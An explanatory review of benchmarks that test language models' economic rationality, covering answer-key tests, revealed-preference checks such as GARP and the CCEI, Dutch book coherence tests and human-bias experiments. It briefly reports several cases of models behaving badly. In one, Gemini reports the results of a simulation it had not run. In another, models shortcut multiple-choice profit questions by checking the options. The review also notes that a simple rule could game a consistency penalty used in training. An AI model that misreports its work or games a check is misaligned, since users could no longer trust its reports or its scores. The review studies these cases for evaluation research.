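The study tested 27 models, ranging from small open ones to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-preview came first on all 13 elements it was given, including some on which every other model scored close to chance. Other large models often solved a familiar problem instead of the one asked. For example, one element requires finding the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o instead found the most satisfaction that a given budget could buy. A customer might not notice this sort of mistake,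 because the working looks competent.

One experiment hid the answer options while the model was reasoning. In one question, a bedding company has 820 urban customers who each want 5.416 items at the current price and 384 suburban customers who each want 2.528. When GPT-4o could see the options, it multiplied each figure by the number of customers and got the correct total of about 5,412 items. When it couldn't, it added 5.416 and 2.528 and concluded that 1,204 customers would buy about eight items between them. It then saw the options, which were all in the thousands, and picked the smallest.

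The options had apparently given GPT-4o a hint about the size of the answer. On questions of this type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the right answer had six digits instead of five, perhaps because a larger number is a stronger hint.

Multiple-choice options also let a model answer without solving the problem. Another question gives a wallet maker's costs and expected prices and asks for the most profitable amount of new investment. An economist would find the point where a little more investment costs as much as it earns, which here is 0.44. GPT-4o instead calculated the profit from each of the four options and chose the highest. In every correct answer that the researchers spot-checked on these profit questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done the same.

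| GPT-4o on profit questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options visible throughout | 33.2% |
| Options hidden during reasoning | 27.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

When the questions had no answer options, no model they tested got more than 10% right, although they did not test o1-preview this way. They also replaced one option in some questions with "No other option is correct". When this was the right answer, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o.

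When a question lists four investments, a model can calculate the profit from each and pick the largest instead of deriving the best investment itself. Raman and colleagues call this shortcut "cheating", in quotation marks, and it does defeat the purpose of the question. It still satisfies the theory of rational choice, which requires only choosing the best option available. But most real decisions do not come with a short list that is certain to contain the best option. Scores on such questions therefore show reasonably well how a model compares known options, but they are weak evidence that it can find those options itself.

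### Rationality Check

Zhou and colleagues took nearly all their material from existing research on people. The benchmark's six domains differ greatly in what earns a high score.

| Domain | One of its tests | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaire about self-reflection | The model's ratings of itself |
| Cognitive science | Logic problems | Share correct |
| Decision-making | Problems that tempt people to ignore how common something is | Share correct |
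| Economics | Overconfidence test | Gap between confidence and performance |
| Game theory | Prisoner's dilemma, played once | How often the model defects |
| Collective rationality | Games that reward coordination | Payoffs, compared with the best and worst possible |

The larger models beat the human average on many of the reasoning and bias tests, but people did better at inductive, deductive and causal reasoning. Most models also did worse than people in game theory, where people scored 0.72 and the lowest model scored 0.36. The exception was text-bison, an older Google model, which scored 0.78.

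Only some of these tests have an answer key. A logic problem has one, but a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and those descriptions are not always consistent. For example, all the models rated themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves, yet most also described themselves as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. Another questionnaire covers appetite for risk, including in recreation such as extreme sports. The axioms don't specify how much anyone should enjoy extreme sports, so a high score is no more or less rational than a low one.

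Whether cooperation is scored as rational depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The game theory domain counts defection as rational when the game has one round or a known number of rounds. The collective domain includes a version without a fixed end and rewards high payoffs, which usually means cooperating. Game theory supports this distinction, since players can rationally cooperate if the game may always continue. But a model that cooperates whichever version it is playing will look irrational in the first domain and rational in the second.

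Nearly all the models beat people in the collective games. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because models vary less than people and stick to one strategy. That helps when everyone should make the same choice, but most models failed a game in which the two players do best by taking turns.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen these questionnaires in training, so a high score could reflect memory. STEER-ME is better protected against this. The newest models it tested date from 2024, and there appear to be no published scores for 2026 models on STEER, STEER-ME or Rationality Check. Models have become much better at mathematics since 2024, so the errors in these studies are a poor guide to the errors current models make.

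### The choices behind STEER's key

The job question is fair because it tells the model to maximise its expected salary. Without that instruction, someone who needed $80,000 a year to cover a mortgage and school fees could sensibly take Job P. A Grade 4 question from the same element gives no such instruction:

- Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500.
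- Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 patients and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000.

The model must say what to do "based solely on this information". On average, Drug X saves 525 patients and harms 325, while Drug Y saves 500 and harms 500, so Drug X is better for anyone who cares only about averages. But a hospital whose priority is to save at least some patients might choose Drug Y, which is more likely to do so. That preference is compatible with all four axioms and conflicts only with Raman and colleagues' convention that the chooser is risk-neutral.

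GPT-4 Turbo's worst domain for this element was medical treatment, where its answers became less reliable but didn't lean towards caution or risk. Raman and colleagues suspect that it was trained to treat medicine as a sensitive subject. Alternatively, questions like this one may be less clear than those about salaries.

STEER also counts ambiguity aversion, the reluctance to bet on unknown odds, as an error, even though serious theorists defend it. It counts loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, as an error too. Raman and colleagues say that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms "imply freedom from cognitive biases", but the axioms rule out loss aversion only if the tester describes outcomes as total wealth, so that having $1,000 is the same outcome whether the agent has just gained or lost money. Suppose an agent loses 2 units of utility for each dollar lost and gains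 1 for each dollar won. It will refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, because the expected utility is (0.5 × 110) − (0.5 × 200) = −45. If the tester describes outcomes as gains and losses, this agent satisfies every axiom.

The label "independence" can also mislead, because in STEER it refers to the condition on menus, not the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. A good score on it is therefore not evidence that a model would avoid Allais's pair of choices.

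Raman and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They chose their answers as a simple reference point and do not believe they are right in every circumstance. Users also set their own rubric, so someone who wants a model to stand in for human subjects can give good grades for human biases. This is a good defence of STEER as a way to compare models, since the same convention applies to all of them. It is less convincing for deciding whether to trust a model with someone's money. A user who wants a moderately cautious adviser can leave out the risk-neutral questions, but would have to specify how cautious the client is to mark them differently.

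STEER-ME often avoids the problem by giving the client's utility function in the question, which makes the answer key much harder to dispute. Giving the function also shows when a model fails to apply it. In questions about spreading spending over time, Raman and colleagues specified a risk-averse person, but 42.7% of the time GPT-4o used a formula suited to someone with linear utility.

### What a right answer leaves open

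Picking Job Q shows that a model can identify the higher expected salary when told to look for it, but not that it would use that standard when helping someone choose a job. The sunk-cost questions come closer to testing a choice, since the template uses the words "would you rather", but a model may recognise a textbook problem and give the textbook answer. Experiments in which models have to act on what they know are a better test of how they would choose, and the results do not always match the models' answers to test questions.

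STEER's questions are also short, and each tests a single element. Real decisions usually require several skills at once. Suppose a decision has five steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 59% of the time. Dependency robustness does not measure this, because it compares scores from separate questions.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, however much money it loses. Choosing Job P loses $2,500 of expected salary, or about 3%, while finishing a doomed factory could lose millions, yet each error lowers the score by one mark. A model with 95% accuracy might make only trivial mistakes, or it might occasionally ruin a client. Raman and colleagues warn that occasional errors could do significant harm even if a model performs better overall.

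It is also unclear what a good score would be. Raman and colleagues did not give STEER to people, and they say that a human baseline would be very useful. Without one, GPT-4 Turbo's 63.6% could be better or worse than the average financial adviser's score. Zhou and colleagues compare models with people, but they took the human scores from earlier studies. They also point out that people get tired during long questionnaires and models do not, so part of the difference in scores may be due to fatigue rather than rationality.

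## Tests of consistency without an answer key

Consistency tests do not need the conventions that an answer key depends on, because the tester only looks for combinations of choices that no stable goal could produce.

Andrews argues that representation theorems are a good foundation for these tests because they hold in both directions. If a model's answers violate the axioms, no objective of the kind the theorem covers can fit them. Answers that satisfy all the axioms do fit some such objective, so no further test of the same answers can show that the model is irrational by that standard. Passing a benchmark that checks only a few selected properties doesn't guarantee this.

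Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers preferences over every possible lottery, but a tester can only ask about some of them. Andrews therefore bases the guarantee on three theorems that apply to a finite list of answers: one about purchases, one about probabilities and one that combines preferences with beliefs. A computer can write the questions and check the answers without human ratings or known outcomes, and a model will answer far more questions than a person would.

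### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a model shops twice for apples and pears, with $10 to spend each time.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Trip 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

On the first trip, the model bought 2 apples and 4 pears, although it could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and had $2 left for more fruit. It therefore apparently ranks the first basket higher. On the second trip, it bought 4 apples and 2 pears, although it could have bought the first basket and had $2 left. If more fruit always ranks above less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

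The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to any number of purchases. A shopper who buys basket X when basket Y costs no more reveals a preference for X over Y. These preferences can form a chain, so if another purchase reveals a preference for Y over Z, the two together reveal a preference for X over Z. GARP requires that a shopper who reveals a preference for X over Z, directly or through a chain, never buys Z when X is cheaper.

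Afriat's theorem, from 1967, says that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function exists that every purchase maximises within its budget. To find such a function, a tester looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility u(t), and a positive number λ(t) that represents the value of an extra dollar on that trip. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at trip t's prices − cost of basket t at trip t's prices)

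In the fruit example, the cost difference is 8 − 10 = −2 both times. The second basket's utility must therefore be at least 2λ(1) lower than the first's, and the first's must be at least 2λ(2) lower than the second's, which is impossible because λ(1) and λ(2) are positive.

The theorem assumes that the shopper can always imagine a slightly better basket. Without that assumption, a model that was indifferent to everything could buy anything and still be consistent. The theorem also doesn't identify a single utility function, because many different functions usually fit the same purchases.

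### The CCEI and its critics

GARP is pass-or-fail, so one slip in 25 purchases counts the same as constant inconsistency. The most common graded measure is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in 1973. To calculate it, the tester shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Buying X then reveals a preference for X over Y only if Y cost at most e times as much as X. The CCEI is the highest value of e, up to 1, below which the contradictions disappear.

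In the fruit example, the basket the model passed up each time cost 80% as much as the one it bought. At any e above 0.8, both comparisons count and conflict. At 0.8 the conflict disappears, so the CCEI is 0.8.

A shopper can fail GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. Suppose someone buys 5 apples and 5 pears when both fruits cost $1 each, and then 2 apples and 8 pears when pears cost $2 and apples still cost $1. On the first trip, both baskets cost $10. On the second, the shopper paid $18 for the second basket when the first would have cost $15. This breaks GARP, but shrinking the first budget by even a cent removes the conflict. Andrews proves that ties like this have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends the whole budget.

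A more serious problem is that the meaning of a score such as 0.8 is unclear. Economists often describe the shortfall from 1 as wasted money. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), a study of people, explains an index of 0.95 by comparing the consumer to someone who "simply threw away 5% of their budget". Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the critical cost efficiency index*, calls this reading questionable. In the fruit example, a model that really prefers the first basket may have overspent only on the second trip. If its tastes changed between trips, it may have bought what it wanted both times and wasted nothing.

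Polisson and Quah (2024) reply with a more careful version of the cost reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. If a shopper's CCEI is 0.8, then whatever their utility function, they could have done as well for about 20% less on at least one trip. There is also some utility function under which they never overspent by more than about 20%. This gives the index a definite meaning, but the 20% refers to the worst trip, not the shopper's total spending.

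Echenique also shows that a person with less stable preferences can get a higher CCEI than a person with more stable ones. This can happen because the index depends only on the worst contradiction. A shopper scores 0.8 whether they make the fruit mistake once in 25 trips or on every trip. Someone who constantly contradicts themselves by small amounts might score 0.95 and look more rational than the shopper who made the fruit mistake once.

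Other measures would rank these shoppers differently. The Houtman-Maks index is based on the largest consistent set of purchases (*Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, 2026). The shopper with one lapse would keep 24 of 25 purchases, while the shopper who wavers constantly might lose many. Money pump indices measure how much money an opponent could extract from the shopper, but Andrews notes that they can jump after a tiny change in a purchase. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2020) defends the CCEI on other grounds, by proving that it is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before the chooser can tell them apart.

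### How often random choosers pass

A test's power is the chance that it detects an inconsistent chooser. Economists usually estimate power by simulating choosers who pick at random and counting how many fail.

The two fruit budgets have very little power. Suppose a program divides each $10 at random, with every split equally likely. It contradicts itself only if it spends more than two thirds of the money on pears on the first trip and more than two thirds on apples on the second. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, so a random chooser passes about 89% of the time. A test has no power at all if prices stay the same and only the budget rises, because a shopper who always spends everything can't fail it.

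More budgets and more goods make the test harder to pass. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. That score cannot be compared directly with one from an easier set of budgets. With two goods, every violation includes a pair of purchases that conflict directly, but a third good makes it possible for a chain of purchases to be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict directly.

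### GPT-3.5's budgets

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the ChatGPT of 2023, 100 points to divide between two goods. The prices changed at random over 25 rounds. There were four versions of the task:

- Risk: two investment accounts, only one of which would pay out
- Time: a payment today and a payment in a month
- Social: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger
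- Food: meat and tomatoes

The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. They ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in total. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample, split between the standard version and two variations. The first variation stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". The second offered 11 fixed options instead of letting the chooser name any split.

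| | Model runs with no violation | Model's average CCEI | People's average CCEI | Model, reversed price wording | Model, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, the model's average CCEI was at least 0.997 in every domain, and always higher than the human subjects' average. Averages in earlier studies of people ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The model was also more consistent than the human subjects on three other indices, including Houtman-Maks, so the result doesn't depend on the CCEI. The test was hard to pass by choosing at random, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

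GPT-3.5's choices under the reversed wording are harder to reconcile with stable preferences. The new wording left every budget unchanged, so a chooser who understood it would have bought the same goods. Instead, the model nearly stopped responding to prices in the risk and time tasks, and in the social task it tended to buy more of whichever payment had become more expensive. People also became less consistent in the risk and time tasks, but their consistency fell less than the model's.

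### Later budget tests

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four models newer than GPT-3.5, running each version 100 times. In the standard version, the model made one decision at a time and could see its earlier ones. Another version put all 25 decisions in a single prompt, and another offered 21 fixed options.

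| Average CCEI | Risk: standard | Risk: single prompt | Risk: fixed options | Social: standard | Social: single prompt | Social: fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

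GPT-3.5 had done much worse with fixed options, but they made almost no difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The two small models still did worse with them, and in most cases worse again when they had to make every decision in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. They do not report results for the reversed price wording, so it is unclear whether newer models still do worse with it.

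GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both score so close to 1 that these budgets can hardly distinguish them. Andrews suggests richer tests with more goods, and perhaps a second model that uses earlier answers to design budgets meant to provoke a contradiction. No GARP scores appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026.

Researchers have also applied revealed-preference tests to choices that don't involve budgets. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GARP and the CCEI to moral questions by repeating a survey with different sets of available answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks several models' choices for six properties, including transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It distinguishes how coherently a model responds to economic content from how well it disregards features that should make no economic difference,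 and finds a clear gap between the two. GPT-3.5 showed the same gap, since its purchases were nearly consistent but changed when only the wording changed.

### Simple rules that pass

A chooser can get a perfect CCEI by following a rule that ignores what the goods are for, such as spending half the money on each of two goods. This rule passes on any set of budgets because it always maximises the product of the two quantities, which is a valid utility function.

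For a shopper buying left and right shoes, however, the rule is foolish. If left shoes cost $1 and right shoes cost $4, a shopper with $40 who follows it spends $20 on each and gets 20 left shoes and 5 right ones. That makes 5 pairs, when the same money could have bought 8. GARP can't detect the mistake, because someone could in principle want 15 spare left shoes.

Because GPT-3.5's choices might have clustered in one place, Chen and colleagues also checked whether it bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. The correlation ranged from −0.95 to −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. But the half-and-half rule would score −1, because spending a fixed sum on each good means buying less of whichever one becomes more expensive.

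GPT-3.5 did not follow that exact rule, but its estimated preferences suggest it may have followed another. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters to the choices in each domain. The first parameter is the weight on one of the two payoffs, and the second is how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other.

| | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Weight, people | Second parameter, GPT-3.5 | Second parameter, people |
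|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

GPT-3.5's values are all close to 0.5, whether it was choosing between meat and tomatoes or between its own pay and a stranger's. Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would produce values of exactly 0.5 and 0.5. For example, if a point bought 3 units of A or 1 unit of B, this rule would put 75 points into A and 25 into B. GPT-3.5 seems to have treated four very different decisions as nearly the same arithmetic problem, although averages cannot prove that it followed this rule.

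Chen and colleagues similarly suspect that the reversed wording led the model to fall back on "50-50 split", a common phrase in text about dividing things. That can only be part of the explanation. A model that always split its points evenly would have had a CCEI of 1, so GPT-3.5 must often have done something else.

Some decision rules pass even though they are bad for almost anyone. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and each point is worth $1 in account A and $3 in account B. A model that always puts its 100 points into A has a 50% chance of $100, but putting them all into B would give it a 50% chance of $300. Its choices still satisfy GARP because they are consistent with wanting only money from account A. The test treats the two accounts as different goods, like apples and pears, and doesn't use the fact that they are equally likely to pay.

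A tester can close this gap by allowing fewer utility functions. Polisson and Quah point out that economists can calculate the CCEI for narrower classes, such as expected utility or functions that always favour a better chance of more money. Under the second class, $100 from A is worth the same as $100 from B but costs three times as many points. One choice like this would limit the model's score to 1/3.

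Andrews proposes using consistency tests in training by penalising a model by 1 minus its CCEI. A model could avoid the penalty entirely by learning a rule such as spending half its budget on each good, though Andrews intends the penalty only to supplement other training signals. Aguiar and Kashaev warn that the penalty might disrupt training in unexpected ways and that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test. They instead trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, which reduced its error in predicting real people's next choice by 31%.

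### The Dutch book program

For beliefs, the equivalent of GARP is the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of stated probabilities obeys the laws of probability exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to event A, 0.38 to event B, and 0.84 to "A or B". If A and B cannot both happen, the last figure should be 0.78. An opponent can treat these probabilities as prices for contracts that pay $100 if the event happens. The opponent buys contracts from the model on A for $40 and on B for $38, and sells it one on "A or B" for $84.

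| What happens | Contract on A | Contract on B | Contract on "A or B" | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$60 | −$38 | −$16 | $6 |
| B | −$40 | +$62 | −$16 | $6 |
| Neither | −$40 | −$38 | +$84 | $6 |

The opponent makes $6 on contracts with a total face value of $300, which is 0.02 per unit staked.

Andrews describes a general method for finding the best Dutch book against any list of probabilities. Let p(i) be the probability that the model gives to event i, and let b(i) be the opponent's stake on it, which is negative if the opponent sells. The opponent's profit is the sum over all the events of

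b(i) × (1 − p(i)) if event i happens, or b(i) × (0 − p(i)) if it does not

A computer finds the stakes that maximize the opponent's lowest possible profit, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Without this limit, the opponent could make a guaranteed profit as large as they liked by betting more. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The highest guaranteed profit is 0 if the probabilities are coherent and positive otherwise.

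The result also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. Moving each figure by 0.02, to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.82, removes the contradiction, but moving each by less would not. This makes the result easier to interpret than the CCEI, at least for someone who never intends to bet.

### Dutch books against current models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books against three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B. They used 30 sets of questions about future events, divided equally between three checks:

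- Negation: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- Thresholds: a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one.
- Rewording: two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the models failed almost every check more than half the time. The table lists some of Gemini's answers and the opponent's guaranteed profit under Andrews's program.

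| Questions | Gemini's answers | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? Will a candidate who is not a Democrat win? | 50% and 55% | 0.025 |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date? Will it not? | 35% and 88% | 0.115 |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date? At least 75%? | 60% and 80% | 0.10 |
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3% and 10% | 0.035 |

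Filbry and colleagues counted violations without measuring their size, so the small inconsistency about the election counts as much as the large one about Taiwan. They also used a setting that adds some randomness to each answer, so a model might have given 50% and 55% even if they had asked the same question twice. One pair of questions was not quite equivalent, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which is coherent if the words have their usual meanings.

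The failures mostly disappeared when the models answered related questions in one chat. Gemini then failed in three of the 30 sets and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no shared set of beliefs to draw on across chats. Within a chat, a model that has put the chance of a blockade at 35% can subtract that from 100% when asked for the chance of no blockade. This gives some protection to a user who asks everything in one conversation, but an opponent could still open a new chat for each bet.

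A model could pass all three checks by answering 50% every time. The example with A and B would expose this, because the probabilities of two exclusive events at 50% each must add up to 100%, but the model would still answer 50% for "A or B". A full Dutch book program would include such combinations.

Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong. In another part of the study, models had to identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments, using probabilities stated in the prompt. After one result, Gemma gave two of the candidates 64% and 36% when it answered without reasoning first. When it could reason, it gave the correct figures, 97% and 3%. Both answers add up to 100%, and no opponent could make a Dutch book against either. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini's probabilities also added up to 100%, but it reported the results of a simulation it had not run and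 gave 85% to a candidate whose correct probability was 26%. With access to a tool for running code, it gave that candidate 27%.

### Beliefs and preferences together

A model can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them when it makes a decision. Echenique and Kota Saito's Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU), published in 2015, tests probabilities and preferences together. The model repeatedly divides a budget between contracts that each pay out in one possible future. Its purchases satisfy SARSEU exactly when they can all be explained by one set of probabilities and one utility function in which extra money never becomes more valuable as the model gets richer.

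Suppose the contracts pay $5 each, some if it rains tomorrow and others if it stays dry.

| | Budget | Rain contract | Dry contract | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $10 | $1 | $2 | 2 rain, 4 dry |
| Round 2 | $20 | $2 | $1 | 8 rain, 4 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second purchase would have cost $16 in the first round, which was too expensive. But in the first round, the model bought more dry contracts than rain contracts although they cost twice as much, which makes sense only if its forecast makes dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. In the second, it bought more rain contracts at double the price, which implies the reverse, so no single forecast fits both rounds.

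In its general form, the axiom covers any list of payoff pairs in which the first payoff is larger than the second. Each possible future and each round must appear as often in first place as in second. The tester divides the price of the first contract in each pair by the price of the second and multiplies the results. SARSEU requires the product to be no more than 1. Here the pairs are 4 (dry) and 2 (rain) from the first round, and 8 (rain) and 4 (dry) from the second. The price ratio is 2 in each pair, so the product is 4 and the purchases fail.

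In August 2026, Andrews found no tests of this kind on language models, and none appear to have followed since. Economists do run such tests on people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) compares subjective expected utility with theories that allow for ambiguity aversion, using an experiment in which people divided money across three possible states. The same test could be given to a language model with little change. Researchers would have to decide whether ambiguity aversion counts as a failure, since SARSEU does not allow it and some rival theories do.

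Even this test would not catch the model that puts everything into account A. Its purchases satisfy SARSEU because they fit an agent who believes that A is almost certain to pay. That belief is false if the question states that the chances are equal, but SARSEU allows the agent to hold any beliefs. To find the mistake, a tester has to fix the probabilities at 50% and check the purchases against them.

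## Tests built from human biases

To build a bias test, researchers pick a mistake that psychologists have found in people and write two versions of a problem that differ in one feature. They then compare a model's answers with the rational answers and with people's answers. *CogBias* (2026) covers 11 kinds of bias and has two versions of every question, one with a trigger for the bias and one without.

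In most of these tests, the feature should not affect the answer. For example, a patient's decision about an operation should not depend on whether the doctor quotes a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. In other tests, the feature should affect the answer, and the mistake is to ignore it.

### A worked example: engineers and lawyers

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 16 experiments for language models, including a test for this bias that Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1973. The test describes Jack, a careful, married 45-year-old who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. His description is drawn at random from a set describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the model must give the probability that he is an engineer. A second version keeps Jack's description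 but changes the set to 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

Neither version has a single correct answer, because people can disagree about how typical Jack is of engineers. But Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, links the two answers:

odds that Jack is an engineer = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (how many times likelier the description is for an engineer than for a lawyer)

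| How well the description fits an engineer | Answer with 70 engineers | Answer with 30 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| As well as it fits a lawyer | 70% | 30% |
| 3 times better | 88% | 56% |
| 10 times better | 96% | 81% |

However a model weighs Jack's description, its odds that he is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high when the group has 70 engineers as when it has 30. A model that answers 80% both times has ignored the number of engineers. People in the original experiment also gave nearly the same probability in both versions.

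GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers all 100 times, and Claude 3 Opus never did. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because Kahneman and Tversky showed each version to a different group, while Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately. A model that sees both can easily notice that only the numbers have changed.

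### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

Bini and colleagues tested 12 models released from 2022 to 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. From each company they took a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has just landed heads is more likely to land tails next. Six were about preferences, such as whether to take $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Each model answered each question 100 times.

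They classed each answer as rational, human-like or other. One of the preference questions has two scenarios:

- The model receives $1,000, then chooses between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more.
- The model receives $2,000, then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

In both scenarios, the safe option leaves the model with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option when the scenario is framed as a gain and gamble when it is framed as a loss, so this pattern counts as human-like. Choosing the safe option both times counts as rational, while gambling both times counts as "other". The "rational" label on this question therefore requires caution as well as consistency, even though an agent that likes risk can gamble both times and satisfy every expected-utility axiom.

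| Large model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

Newer or larger models had more rational beliefs but less rational preferences. The next table gives the estimated change in the share of answers, in percentage points.

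| | Large new model compared with older model | Large new model compared with small new model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: rational | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences: human-like | +27 | +22 (not statistically significant) |
| Beliefs: rational | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs: human-like | −33 | −16 |

A forecasting task gave similar results for beliefs. The models were given a chart of a series in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. Small models forecast as though that fraction were larger than it was, as people do. Large models were about right one step ahead but made the same mistake as people five steps ahead.

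Bini and colleagues suggest that preferences become more human-like because companies train models on human ratings of their answers, and that beliefs improve because larger models learn more statistics. They did not test either explanation. The size comparison is also imperfect because it treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4o scores higher on the general-knowledge exam the study uses to describe its models.

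Telling models to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, though the evidence for the second increase is weak. Adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not help further. Another prompt summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human mistakes and told the models to avoid them. On three questions about gambles, the share of rational answers was 29 points lower with this prompt than with the simple instruction. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the summary may also have steered the models towards the answers people usually give.

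### Earlier tests

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

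| 150 puzzles of this sort | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models rarely made the typical human mistake because they did not understand the question. As models grew, they first made it more often than people do, then almost stopped making it. Step-by-step working explains only part of this improvement, since ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when it was told not to work that way.

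*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) measured how strong a bias was, rather than counting biased answers, by fitting economists' formulas for human choices to the models' choices. In the formula for gambles, a gain of x dollars is worth x^α and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^β. If α and β are both 1, a λ of 2 means that a $100 loss matters as much as a $200 gain. In the formula for delays, x dollars after a delay d are worth x ÷ (1 + kd) today. If k is 0.1 per month, $1,000 in ten months is worth $500 now.

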